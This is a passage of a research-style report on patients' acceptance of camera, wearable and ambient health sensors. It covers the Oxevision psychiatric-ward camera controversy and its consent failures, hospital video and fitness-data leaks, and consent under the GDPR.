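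A vendor asked why the system should need a patient's explicit permission when a nurse looking in at night does not. A nurse replied that the software, unlike a nurse looking in, automatically records physiological data. One patient doubted that staff would switch the system off for someone who declined. Any plan to protect patients by making a sensor optional depends on patients believing that it will be off if they decline.

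Only three patients took part, and all had experience as advocates, so they may have been more critical than most. Participants were also not judging a particular product, because Australian psychiatric wards did not yet use one. In Britain, where some wards did, complaints reportedly led at least one hospital trust to stop. *A Survey of Preferences for Sensing Technologies* found less opposition. Of 83 patients on an acute psychiatric unit, 65% said they would wear a visible sensor and 54% would allow monitoring around the clock, while 20% would not. Those questions were about sensors worn on the body, so the two results are consistent if patients object most to a camera where they sleep.

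### Trust, sharing and disclosure

People can be uneasy about a recording and still trust whoever keeps it. *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, by Deeney, Sonig and colleagues, reports 2023 interviews with 20 American adolescents and 20 of their caregivers about devices that continuously record things like movement, voice and facial expression for mental health care. The adolescents came from a laboratory study testing such tools. Fifteen adolescents and 14 caregivers considered the data highly sensitive. One caregiver said that a doctor already sees your naked body, but that access to emotions is like access to "the naked naked". More than half of the participants wanted to be able to pause the recording, for example during a family argument or a funeral.

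Yet 28 of the 40 expressed moderate to high trust in existing protections, and nobody expressed low trust. Some assumed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered the data. Deeney and colleagues point out that it often does not. So part of this trust rests on a mistake, and a clinic that relied on it would be relying on patients not finding out. Trust in the clinic also didn't extend to outsiders: 18 caregivers and nine adolescents were reluctant to share the data beyond the clinical team. (The researchers sorted people into "high", "moderate" and "low" from what they said, so these counts are rougher than answers to a fixed question.)

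*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, reports 102 interviews, including ones with 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. Many of the professionals' worries were unrelated to data leaks. Developers, more than the others, doubted that consumer devices produce reliable data. All three groups warned that the diagnostic categories used to check such tools are themselves questionable. If they are right, patients could give up privacy for measurements that mean little.

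Patients may also want to know when AI is used in their care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) present a Pew Research Center survey in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*. The survey of 3,488 people, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, was designed to represent all US adults. In it, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. 81% said the provider or office should tell them when AI helps make a diagnosis, compared with 56% when it schedules an appointment.

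Most respondents (53%) said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI. While 21% were comfortable with the say they had, 63% wanted more, and 46% didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. A separate poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, covered in HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), found that 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

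Pew asked about AI in general, so its figures don't measure how people feel about a gait camera. They do suggest that switching off a sensor wouldn't address every concern, since a patient assessed from a single shank sensor would probably still want to know that a model had produced the result.

### Cameras, wearables and room sensors compared

The five-day stays in the sensor-equipped house in Britain, described earlier, are the most useful comparison for Ines. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues (2022) interviewed the 12 patients and their 12 companions on the last day of their stay. Besides the wristbands and wall cameras, the house had sensors on water pipes, appliances and walls. Outside the agreed filming hours, the cameras recorded people only as silhouettes.

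The 24 participants liked the wristbands least. One got an itchy rash, and another said that putting the bands on "when you've got the shakes" would be a nightmare. At least two had jobs that forbid wearing anything on the wrist. Everyone accepted the silhouette cameras in the shared rooms, and some got used to them within minutes. Nobody objected to the room sensors. All but one participant said they would have the whole system at home for long periods, up to a year.

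The interviews don't offer a fair comparison between cameras and wristbands. Participants wore a second device on each wrist for a company working with the researchers, and wearing four bands would annoy almost anyone. The cameras that were on all day were in shared rooms and produced outlines. A single wristband might have compared better with a colour camera by the bed. The house had no pressure-sensing floor, so the interviews also can't be used to compare a walkway with the other sensors.

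*Long-Term Home-Monitoring Sensor Technology in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* reports a similar result from a much smaller test, in which four patients lived with three body-worn sensors and seven room sensors for four weeks. The average acceptance score was 87% for the body-worn sensors and 100% for the room sensors. The patients still wore the body-worn sensors for about 15 hours a day.

In surveys, people who are only imagining the devices tend to prefer other sensors to cameras. Yi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation*, surveyed 506 Chinese adults online about care devices that estimate emotions, and found that they preferred wearables to cameras. Three-quarters of the respondents were healthy young or middle-aged adults, and only 20 were patients in rehabilitation. Igarashi and Nihei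 (2023), in *Survey on the Acceptance of Ambient Sensors*, surveyed 400 Japanese people aged 65 or over who lived alone or as a couple. They were somewhat resistant to cameras and microphones at home, and less resistant to sensors for doors, temperature or water flow.

The largest of these surveys measured how much a camera matters compared with other things. Becker, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the preference of devices that can measure movement among people*, recruited 1,040 people who had spent more than 24 hours in an Australian hospital during the previous five years. Each person saw ten pairs of imaginary movement-monitoring systems and picked one from each pair. The systems differed in seven features, and a statistical model then gave each feature a weight, β. If two systems are otherwise identical, the model's probability that someone picks the one with the feature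 is

1 / (1 + e^−β).

The weight for having no camera was 0.153, which means that a respondent would choose a system without a camera over an otherwise identical one with a camera about 54% of the time. Setting up in two minutes rather than 15 had a weight of 0.253, or 56%. Accuracy, which the survey explained in terms of false alarms, had by far the largest weight, at 0.711, or 67%, for a system that is wrong once in 100 cases rather than once in five.

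Becker and colleagues found that patients chose the camera-free system 54% of the time, and conclude that patients appear indifferent to cameras. But the result would also be 54% if 8% of patients always refused the camera and the other 92% chose at random (8% plus half of 92%). A clinic could install cameras with little objection if all its patients were indifferent, but if they were split this way, about one in twelve would need another way to get a diagnosis.

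| Study | People asked | How | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues | 24 in Britain, half with Parkinson's | Interviews after five days' use | Silhouette cameras and room sensors over wristbands |
| *Long-Term Home-Monitoring Sensor Technology* | 4 with Parkinson's | Questionnaires after four weeks' use | Room sensors slightly over body-worn ones |
| Yi and colleagues | 506 in China, mostly healthy and under 46 | Online survey | Wearables over cameras |
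| Igarashi and Nihei | 400 in Japan, aged 65 or over | Online survey | Door, temperature and water sensors over cameras and microphones |
| Becker and colleagues | 1,040 former hospital patients in Australia | Choices between imaginary systems | No camera, by a small margin |

Living with sensors may partly explain why people in some studies minded cameras less and straps more, but the studies also differ in country, age, type of camera and willingness to volunteer. People can also recognize problems with wearables without taking part in a trial. In *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive sensing*, members of the public who were helping to design home monitoring preferred contactless sensors, one of them because her mother kept forgetting to put on her fall-detection necklace. They also didn't want cameras in their bedrooms, so the researchers developed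 Wi-Fi and radar sensors instead.

There is less evidence on the views of stroke survivors. *Self-Reported Acceptance of a Wearable Activity Monitor in Persons With Stroke* (Nam, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers do not yet understand well how stroke survivors feel about wearables, let alone how they would rank them against cameras. In one small study covered by the review *Evaluating the Usability of Inertial Measurement Units for Measuring and Monitoring Activity*, four survivors gave their views on sensors worn as rings. Three would wear them for a prolonged period if clinicians endorsed them, and the fourth thought they would not help his pain.

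### The number of sensors

Respondents in Becker and colleagues' study did not always prefer fewer sensors. Compared with six sensors on the head, chest and all four limbs, they preferred a single chest sensor, and also a set of four, one on each limb. But they showed no preference for two sensors over six, whether the two were on the chest and head or on the chest and one arm. The researchers suspect that people dislike having something attached to the head. That would explain the result for the chest-and-head pair, but not for the chest-and-arm pair, which has no head sensor.

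Some older people want more sensors. Participants in *Social Robots and Sensors for Enhanced Aging at Home* liked wearables because they work anywhere, and room sensors because nobody can forget to put them on. They agreed that having both would be better, since a person who takes off the wearable for a bath may fall in the bathroom.

People's habits also affect which sensors suit them. *Older persons' experiences with wearable sensor-based fall risk screening in free-living conditions* cites earlier interviews by Reeder and colleagues, which found that older women with active lives were especially keen on wearables. Sensors fixed in the home, such as on a kitchen wall, collect little data on people who are usually out.

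A developer can't assume that patients will be pleased whichever sensor is removed. Singh and Biswas's freezing detector keeps the camera and drops the wearable, a choice that many people in the British house would have made, but it would suit the psychiatric patients in Gooding's workshop very badly. An any-subset model could serve both groups if it works about equally well with either sensor and the clinic lets patients choose. The Australian results suggest that patients may regret their choice if it produces many more false alarms.

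### What changes people's minds

Hiding people's features makes cameras more acceptable in some rooms. Of the 24 people in the British house, 16 would consider a silhouette camera in their own bedroom, where some would have refused ordinary video, but only 5 would consider one in the bathroom. The hospital patients in Becker and colleagues' study, by contrast, had no measurable preference between identifiable and non-identifiable footage (β = 0.025). Perhaps people expect less privacy in hospital, or assume that staff will see them undressed anyway.

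A silhouette may protect people's privacy less than they think. One participant with Parkinson's disease said that his silhouette getting dressed "wouldn't be interesting to anybody", but gait-recognition systems identify people from silhouettes. The main benefit of blurring, and an important one, is that it spares people the embarrassment of being seen naked.

Control over recording also reassures people, even if they never use it. In the house, everyone had a tablet that could pause the sensors or delete data, but nobody used it to do either. Still, ten of the 24 thought participants should control the recording in a home system. Two preferred to leave it to the researchers, one because he might not bother to film himself and the other because he might skew the data by always recording the same activity. A couple pointed out that touch screens are hard to use with Parkinson's disease and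 asked for a large button.

Patients' willingness to be recorded probably depends most on whether the recording will help them. Hanrahan, Lumsdon and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, interviewed 72 people with Parkinson's disease and 20 carers in six countries between June 2023 and February 2026. Many hoped that a wearable would show the neurologist what a short appointment misses, and some wanted data to back up a request for different medication. One man said he was ready to "trade a bit of privacy for more time having fun". Several people wanted to see the data themselves, and some feared that clinics would use remote monitoring as an excuse to cut appointments.

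Older people may approve of a monitoring camera without wanting one yet. The review *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* describes a Canadian study by Londei and colleagues, who showed 25 older people with a history of falls a six-minute film about a fall-detecting camera system. Almost all (96%) were at least partly in favour, but only 48% said they would use it. The rest would want it only if they were left to live alone or their health got worse. Older people in *Informing existing technology acceptance models* thought video surveillance acceptable only for someone with advanced cognitive decline, and never pictured themselves in that condition. People who reach that stage may no longer be able to consent to a camera.

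### Stigma, comfort and dignity

People would still dislike much about sensors even if nobody ever stole or misused their data. Hanrahan and colleagues spoke to a 45-year-old woman who said sensors on the ankles look like the tags worn by people under curfew. The shank sensor in Ines's test sits close to that spot. A 53-year-old man didn't want anyone to see a device and pity him. For people who haven't told their friends or employer about the disease, a visible sensor can reveal the diagnosis more directly than a database breach. Others don't mind, and one man in the British house said his wristbands made him feel like James Bond.

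Comfort can conflict with accuracy. Hanrahan's team told people that the lower back generally gives better measurements than the wrist, then asked where they would like to wear a sensor. Many chose the wrist because a watch is familiar and easy to reach. Small fastenings and charging ports are hardest to manage when medication wears off and tremor gets worse, which is also when the recording would be most informative. Carers expected to have to do the charging and troubleshooting.

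Some patients don't want to watch themselves decline. The one person in the British house who rejected long-term monitoring had a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which had returned around the time of his stay. He found it strange to think of sensors continuously charting his "decline into illness". A woman in Hanrahan's study said she was scared of seeing herself get worse day by day. Removing one of three sensors wouldn't help either of them if the other two still showed the decline.

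Being watched also changes how people behave. One companion in the house said that she and her partner cuddled less than they did at home. Others tried to look busy during the filmed hours, or cut short their trips out so that the sensors would have more to record. These changes disrupt the couple's life together and weaken the medical case for home recording, which is supposed to capture ordinary life.

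In *Citizens’ perceptions of the ethics of telepalliative care*, members of the public discussed remote end-of-life care in intensive care units. Cameras and the feeling of being observed came up in 10 of 12 focus groups. One person said that nobody wants "to die on camera", and found it scary to imagine their children having a video of them dying. Encryption would make strangers less likely to see such a video, but the family might still have it.

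These burdens give patients a reason to want fewer sensors, whatever the attack experiments show. Removing the ankle sensor may barely improve Ines's anonymity if the video stays, but it could spare her a rash or an awkward question.

### Who is missing from the answers

Many of these results are people's predictions about themselves, which can be wrong in either direction. *Home health monitoring around the time of surgery* mentions a focus group by Papi and colleagues in which people with osteoarthritis looked at a prototype wearable and felt they couldn't wear it at night. When patients having joint replacements wore a different device at home, none complained of discomfort at night. In Hanrahan's study, 39% of those with Parkinson's disease had never used a wearable. Even when people have tried a camera, five days is too short to find out how they would feel about it after a year.

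Relying on volunteers can also bias the results. People who hate the idea of cameras at home are unlikely to move into a house full of them, so the acceptance of the British system by 23 of 24 participants is weak evidence of how many patients at an ordinary clinic would accept it. All 24 were White British, and those with Parkinson's disease had a mild to moderate form. Hanrahan and colleagues sought out groups that research often misses, but 86% of their participants with Parkinson's disease were White, and they too expect that people open to technology were more likely to volunteer. Deeney and colleagues contacted 63 people and interviewed 40. The other 23 may have been busy, or they may have had the strongest objections to being studied.

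In hospitals, researchers have often asked staff rather than patients. *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring*, a review of fall prevention, notes that research on remote video monitoring has mostly covered the views of staff and much less often those of patients and families. Patients with cognitive impairment are among the most likely to be put under closer observation, and they are harder to interview. A clinic could fill part of this gap with little extra work by recording how many patients decline each sensor and asking them why.

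## Cameras and wearables in actual care

Many hospitals already watch patients with cameras and software. These systems mostly monitor patients rather than diagnose them. For example, they estimate a sleeping patient's pulse or warn a nurse that someone is getting out of bed. None of them would show whether Ines has Parkinson's disease. But hospitals have used them for years on people who are ill and can't easily leave, and their use has led to complaints, official findings and leaks of a kind not yet seen with gait models.

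The best-documented system is Oxevision, which puts infrared cameras in the bedrooms of English psychiatric hospitals. Its maker, the University of Oxford spin-out Oxehealth, renamed itself and the product LIO in 2025, though most people still say Oxevision. About half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS organisations that run these hospitals, use it, according to Woodward's BBC report *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*.

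### What Oxevision records

The camera sits in a white box near the ceiling. It tracks a patient's pulse by detecting "micro-blushes" of the skin, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. The system also estimates breathing and follows movement and sleep. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes one trust's leaflet, which tells patients that the camera records no sound and can't see into the bathroom. The software can still alert staff if a patient has been in the bathroom for a long time.

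Staff who monitor mental health in-patients by camera normally see them only briefly. The Care Quality Commission, England's health-care regulator, describes video clips of up to 15 seconds, either clear or blurred, in its guide for inspectors, *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* (2025). Staff typically see a clear clip when they check a patient's pulse or breathing, and a blurred one when they respond to an alert.

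Those limits apply to what staff see on the ward, but the camera records much more. Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that it films unblurred video around the clock. At least one trust lets staff request recordings when investigating an incident. A patient who hears only about the 15 seconds therefore doesn't know how much video exists or who else can open it.

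### Consent from one trust to the next

Camden and Islington, a London trust, suspended Oxevision after a patient complained, but other trusts went on installing it under very different rules. The fullest comparison comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex. In 2026 it asked trusts elsewhere in England how they used the cameras and published four of the answers in its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026).

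The North East London trust began with a pilot in a seclusion room, where staff isolate a patient from others on the ward. Under its first procedure, staff were to tell patients about the camera but not ask for consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would discuss the objection and comply "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023, the trust had reversed this for ordinary bedrooms, where the camera was supposed to stay off unless the patient agreed or staff had identified a particular need. In the first half of 2024, it installed the system in every bedroom of eight more wards.

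A year later, the trust's own reviewers recommended removing Oxevision from all bedrooms. They found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, although the written rule had required consent for almost two years. Psychiatric patients may need the staff who ask for their consent to approve their going outside or going home, so refusing can feel risky. The reviewers also found too little evidence that the system did what the trust had bought it to do.

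Oxford Health, by contrast, had asked for consent from the start, and by June 2026 it expected to have the cameras in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. Its clinicians can override a refusal if the patient lacks the mental capacity to decide and they judge the camera to be in the patient's best interest. The trust had its own worries about the supplier. Its report on the first pilot mentioned a need for "greater transparency and openness", and the trust once stopped using the system until the company had answered concerns about governance and security.

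East London uses the cameras only in seclusion rooms and has no standard process for seeking consent. It argues that patients there are often too distressed to discuss it meaningfully, and that asking every time could delay safety monitoring or upset them further. Patients can object, but they can't opt out unless the clinicians agree. South London and Maudsley didn't seek consent either. It put up signs, held sessions to explain the system, and allowed objections. It also ran Oxevision for three years throughout a unit that housed only one woman, after deciding on her behalf that this was in her best interests.

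In Essex, the trust EPUT's 2024 procedure allowed staff to turn off the camera in one room if the clinical team agreed first. The ward monitor then displayed "Camera off".

| Trust | Where the cameras are | What happens if the patient says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and suites for people whom police bring in during a crisis | On |
| Oxford Health | Nearly all mental health wards | Off in bedrooms, with exceptions for patients who lack capacity |
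| East London | Seclusion rooms on 13 wards | On, if staff choose to use it |
| South London and Maudsley | None since 2022 | Was on |
| Essex | Bedrooms | On until 2026, off since then |

The last column matters because many patients on these wards are too ill, frightened or medicated to object to a camera, so the trust records all of them if the camera is on by default.

### National guidance and the case of Miss B

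NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to mental health providers about these cameras in September 2023. In February 2025 it published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which sets out eight principles and tells staff always to seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask someone with legal authority, such as a parent or a court-appointed deputy. If nobody has that authority, they should make a documented decision in the patient's best interests. They must reassess capacity when the patient's condition changes, and ask the patient for consent again if capacity returns.

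Under the principles, the care plan should also explain how the trust will use the data and how the patient can withdraw consent. Using the data for anything except that patient's care requires further consent or another lawful basis. A trust must never apply a technology as a "blanket approach" to everyone on a ward, which NHS England warns could be unlawful.

Always-on cameras in every seclusion room are hard to reconcile with that last rule. East London's argument about distress is reasonable for a patient in the middle of a crisis, but it supports deciding case by case and asking again the next morning. It doesn't justify a trust having no standard process for asking.

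The CQC guide, last updated in August 2025, tells inspectors to look for consent or a best-interests assessment, an individual care plan, staff training, and rules on who can see the data. It says that trusts should not use the cameras covertly or to cut staff numbers. It also suggests putting up clear signs, which inform patients about the cameras but don't give them a way to refuse.

In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles unresolved complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint from a woman known as Miss B. She had entered a ward in Essex in October 2021. Staff observed her one-to-one at first, but she later spent time alone in her room with the camera. She told the BBC that staff never asked for her consent, refused to turn the system off, and contradicted one another about whether it was recording her and how long the video was kept. She described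 "constantly being watched, like never being alone, but also no-one's there".

Williamson lists four failings from the ombudsman's report, which the BBC saw. The trust hadn't sought Miss B's consent, given her adequate information, turned the camera off when she asked, or kept enough records to explain how it was using the system in her care. The ombudsman found that these failings had worsened her anxiety and undermined her trust. It ordered the trust to pay her £925, and the trust apologised.

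Better rules, properly followed, would have prevented much of this harm. Miss B asked for the camera to be off, and the trust only had to agree. Removing the camera from every bedroom would also have protected her, along with any patient too unwell to ask, but it would have taken the system away from patients who wanted it.

Hiding the picture would not solve every problem in Miss B's account. She said staff would remark on how long she had been in the shower and ask her to hurry because they were getting "loads of alerts". If the camera in her room matched the one in the leaflet, it couldn't see her in the shower and could only register that she had left the bedroom for the bathroom and not come back. A blurred image would not have spared her those remarks, and neither would the radar systems that CQC says are in development, which show a stick figure or a dot, if they also timed her showers.

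After the ruling, the Essex trust considered pausing Oxevision but kept it with new controls. The camera now stays off until the patient gives informed consent, according to board papers cited in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), a summary by Stop Oxevision, a campaign of people with experience of psychiatric care. The same summary mentions a 2025 review of how the trust handled consent, which gave only "limited assurance". The North East London findings are a reason to check whether the new rule works in practice, because if almost no patients decline, they may not feel free to do so.

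Rachel Harger, a lawyer for the campaigners, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, patients can't meaningfully agree to round-the-clock filming unless there is a clear, evidence-based reason for it, so a trust has to show that the camera helps before asking patients for consent.

### Whether the cameras make patients safer

The company and the trusts have a serious case for the cameras. At night, staff can check patients remotely instead of with a torch, which several nurses in Gooding's workshop hated using. Oxford Health hoped that the cameras would improve sleep and privacy and shorten admissions. It reported generally positive feedback from staff and patients, although a failure of its clinical computer systems limited the evaluation. East London values the system as an extra safeguard and as a way to take and document vital signs in seclusion, where approaching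 a patient is often unsafe and patients sometimes refuse to let anyone near.

LIO says that its system flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 other self-harm events on Essex wards alone, and that this helped staff save lives. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a Press Association report from October 2026, also cites Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, as saying that the system supported staff in responding to possible serious harm in 1,774 incidents. Cozens told the inquiry that the platform may not suit everyone. Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered, "Possibly, yes".

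Some of those alerts may well have saved lives. But we can't tell from the totals how many incidents staff would have found anyway on their rounds, how many the software missed, or how many alarms were false. Finding out requires comparing wards that have the cameras with similar wards that don't.

Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, two statisticians from the University of Oxford, reviewed 45 papers on Oxevision for the Lampard Inquiry. In their evidence (Lampard Inquiry, 2026), they said it is risky to compare a ward before and after it gets cameras, because something else may change in the same months, such as the way staff give a medicine. Comparing one ward that has cameras with one that doesn't can also mislead if, say, the second ward is short of nurses. Donnelly's remedy is to study several wards in each group over the same period.

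NHS England commissioned a systematic review of research on surveillance in psychiatric wards, which concluded that the evidence "does not support" using such technology to improve safety or care or to reduce costs. According to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*, the review looked at nine studies of Oxevision. The review's conclusion means that trusts filmed people in their bedrooms for years without good evidence that it helped, though the cameras may have a benefit that weak studies failed to detect.

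Campaigners argue that the cameras do harm. Wilkinson reports that some patients have been so frightened of being watched that they slept in the bathroom or the corridor. Ellie, a former patient, told Novara Media that she had "actively protested" and that staff had treated her as unreasonably difficult (*NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, 2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists sees a role for digital monitoring but wants independent research, consent where appropriate, and no blanket use.

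The most serious allegation against Oxevision is that it has contributed to deaths. Williamson writes that it has been "linked to at least four inpatient deaths", but a link is not a finding that the camera caused a death. In one case, an inquest heard that the alerts for a 16-year-old's bedroom were muted and that she was left alone for 28 minutes, although she was supposed to have one-to-one care. In another, Tammy Smith told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and contributed to the paranoia of her daughter, Sophie Alderman, who killed herself in an Essex hospital in 2022. Nina Ali, a lawyer who represents 120 victims, says that people have died because staff ignored, misunderstood or muted alerts.

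The inquest evidence reported by the BBC doesn't establish why staff left the 16-year-old alone, so it's unclear whether removing the camera would have saved her. The camera made her less safe if staff left her because they thought the system was monitoring her, but if they were careless or overstretched, the same thing could have happened in a room without one. Either way, someone should have been with her. One trust told Democracy for Sale that it had dismissed three people over a death in March 2023, and that the technology was never designed to replace staff's responsibilities. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, says the Essex trust admitted in October 2025 to "the possibility" that staff were misusing Oxevision.

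The dispute continued in late 2026. The inquiry's lead lawyer, Nicholas Griffin, complained that the Essex trust had given only a few days' notice of "very substantial changes" to its use of the cameras, according to the BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that on October 20, families' lawyers asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. The chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make early recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). Her final recommendations are not due until 2028. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is also investigating the company after campaigners questioned whether it collects,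 keeps and uses patients' data lawfully.

### Cameras that try to prevent falls

Cozens also told the inquiry that Oxevision had prevented falls on a dementia ward. US hospitals that put AI cameras in patients' rooms often do so to prevent falls. The software monitors the bed and alerts a nurse or a remote observer when a patient starts to get up. Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Georgia, expanded its use of these cameras to five hospitals in 2026.

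People with Parkinson's disease fall often, so Ines could be monitored by one of these cameras during an ordinary hospital stay, long before any clinic used a machine-learning model to assess her walking. The camera would also be better justified than one in a gait test, because a nurse who arrives in time can prevent a broken hip.

A hospital that installs cameras to prevent falls can easily mistake a chance drop for evidence that they work. For example, a hypothetical ward with 30 full beds and an average of three falls per 1,000 patient-days should expect about eight falls in a 90-day quarter, or 2,700 patient-days. If it installs cameras and records only five falls the next quarter, that is a drop of more than a third. But if falls happen independently and at a constant rate, the ward would have five or fewer in about 18% of quarters without changing anything. Telling a real improvement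 from chance would require data from several wards over a much longer period, and some of those wards would have to go without cameras for comparison.

If the camera does prevent falls, removing it could do harm, but a hospital can still record less. Software that only detects someone leaving the bed doesn't need to store the video, and an observer can often judge what is happening from a blurred picture. Patients who can safely walk to the toilet don't need the camera, and staff should turn it off for other patients once the risk has passed.

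### Nurses on camera

A bedroom camera also records the staff who come in, and a nurse may enter dozens of bedrooms in a shift. Consent rules are almost entirely about patients. If a patient chooses to have the camera on, a nurse who comes to change a dressing can avoid being recorded only by refusing to do the job.

The footage can affect a nurse's career. East London allows staff to request recordings for incident reviews and investigations. The CQC guide says the cameras are a therapeutic tool and that hospitals shouldn't use them like ordinary security cameras, except in unusual cases such as checking an allegation that a member of staff abused a patient. That exception is hard to object to, because a patient on a psychiatric ward may struggle to be believed and the video could also clear an innocent nurse.

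Managers could also use the system to see how quickly each nurse answers alerts or how long they spend in a room. A radar sensor or a log of alerts could provide the same times, so replacing the camera would stop the filming of staff but not necessarily the monitoring of their work. Ending that monitoring would take a rule about what managers may look at. The CQC guide requires hospitals to tell staff that the system is in use, and its rule against cutting staff numbers addresses what is probably many nurses' greatest fear.

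### Leaks and snooping

The people most likely to look at a patient's recording without permission may already work at the hospital. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) states that health organisations sent the regulator more than 300 reports of unauthorised access between January and mid-November. Some staff had looked up people they knew, and some had shared what they found. The reports concern medical records in general, not video specifically, but if Ines's clinic kept her gait video in her record, a neighbour on the staff could watch it out of curiosity.

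Dropping a sensor would leave less to see for someone who opens a patient's record without permission, but the diagnosis and the doctor's notes would still be there. It helps more to limit who can open a record, log every access, and check the logs. The ICO wrote to more than 200 health leaders asking for their personal assurance that such measures work.

Outsiders have also obtained hospital video. In March 2021, hackers broke into Verkada, an American company that runs internet-connected security cameras for other organisations. They gained administrator access through a poorly secured support-team server, which let them view live feeds from about 150,000 cameras. The US Federal Trade Commission later said that the feeds showed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The hackers shared a video from a Florida hospital with reporters that showed staff holding a man down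 on a bed, exposing the staff as well as the patient.

The hospitals might have been exposed even if they had managed their own passwords well, because an account at the supplier could open every customer's cameras. Verkada could have prevented the intrusion by securing that server and limiting its support tools' access. A hospital can't fix a supplier's server, but it can keep internet-connected cameras out of places where patients undress, or choose a camera that processes video on site. In a 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Verkada agreed to overhaul its security and to pay a $2.95 million penalty for its marketing emails.

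A worse leak came to light in India in February 2025. Police in Gujarat found that people were using YouTube to advertise videos of women being given injections and gynaecological examinations at a maternity hospital in Rajkot, and selling the full recordings on Telegram, a messaging service. Hackers had got into the hospital's security cameras, reportedly because the system still had a factory-style password, "admin123".

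A better password would probably have stopped these hackers, but removing the camera would have left no video for anyone to obtain. This would not have affected the patients' care, since no doctor needed the video to examine or treat them. The case is the clearest example of harm that fewer sensors would have prevented, but it is also an unusually easy one. A gait clinic films patients for a medical reason, so before removing its cameras it would have to weigh the leak it might prevent against the information it would lose.

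Wearable data have also been exposed. In 2021 Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, found an online database with no password belonging to GetHealth, a company that gathers data from fitness trackers and health apps. It held more than 61 million records, many from Fitbit devices and Apple's health software. Some included people's names, dates of birth, weight, height, sex and location. The company closed the database after Fowler reported it. There is no public evidence that anyone else copied the data.

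A password would have prevented the exposure. Removing one sensor from the trackers would have helped much less, because the names and dates of birth came from people's accounts rather than the sensors. Storing the names separately from the measurements would have helped more. Someone who found only the movement data would have had to try to identify people through the kind of matching that Koffman and colleagues tested, which had a high failure rate.

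## Legal and ethical analysis of consent and data governance

It is fairly straightforward to ask a patient like Miss B for permission for a camera in one bedroom. Asking Ines for permission to record her walking at home for two years would be harder, because neither she nor the clinic can know everything the recordings will capture or what future software will infer from them.

### Four conditions for valid consent

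Medical ethics and data protection law both generally expect a person who consents to have received and understood the relevant information, to be free to refuse, and to be able to withdraw later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires consent to be specific to a purpose and, for health data, explicit.

Continuous sensing makes it hard to give people the relevant information. Wang and colleagues estimated sex, age and smoking from a day of wrist movement, which no consent form written before such models existed could have mentioned. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers can also label old images for new behaviours. A promise about how data will be used can outlast a list of possible inferences, which will soon be out of date. The clinic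 can tell Ines that it will measure freezing and severity, and that it will ask her again before looking for anything else. It can also ask in advance whether she wants to hear about accidental findings, such as signs of early dementia.

People rarely read long consent documents, so they may not understand what they are agreeing to, according to the review *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*. Even people who understood the form may stop thinking about the sensor. Martinez-Martin and colleagues cite research in which people who had agreed to continuous recording became less careful over time and revealed things they may not have meant to. They suggest visible reminders that recording is going on. They also want participants to know that the research team is not their care team, and that it may be a long time before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, a participant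 who falls at home might wait for help from researchers who won't see the video for months.

Her freedom to refuse depends on her relationship with the clinic. She needs her neurologist for prescriptions, and may worry that refusing will make her seem difficult. A recital in the GDPR warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation asking is a public authority. With wearables, refusing the terms often means not getting the device at all. *A protocol for the evaluation of a wearable device* describes an alternative. The researchers planned to send a free wristband to 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease to help them manage drooling. After the study, the researchers would switch off the sharing of research data, and participants would keep the wristband and its app. A clinic could offer the same arrangement from the first day to patients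 who want the device but not the research.

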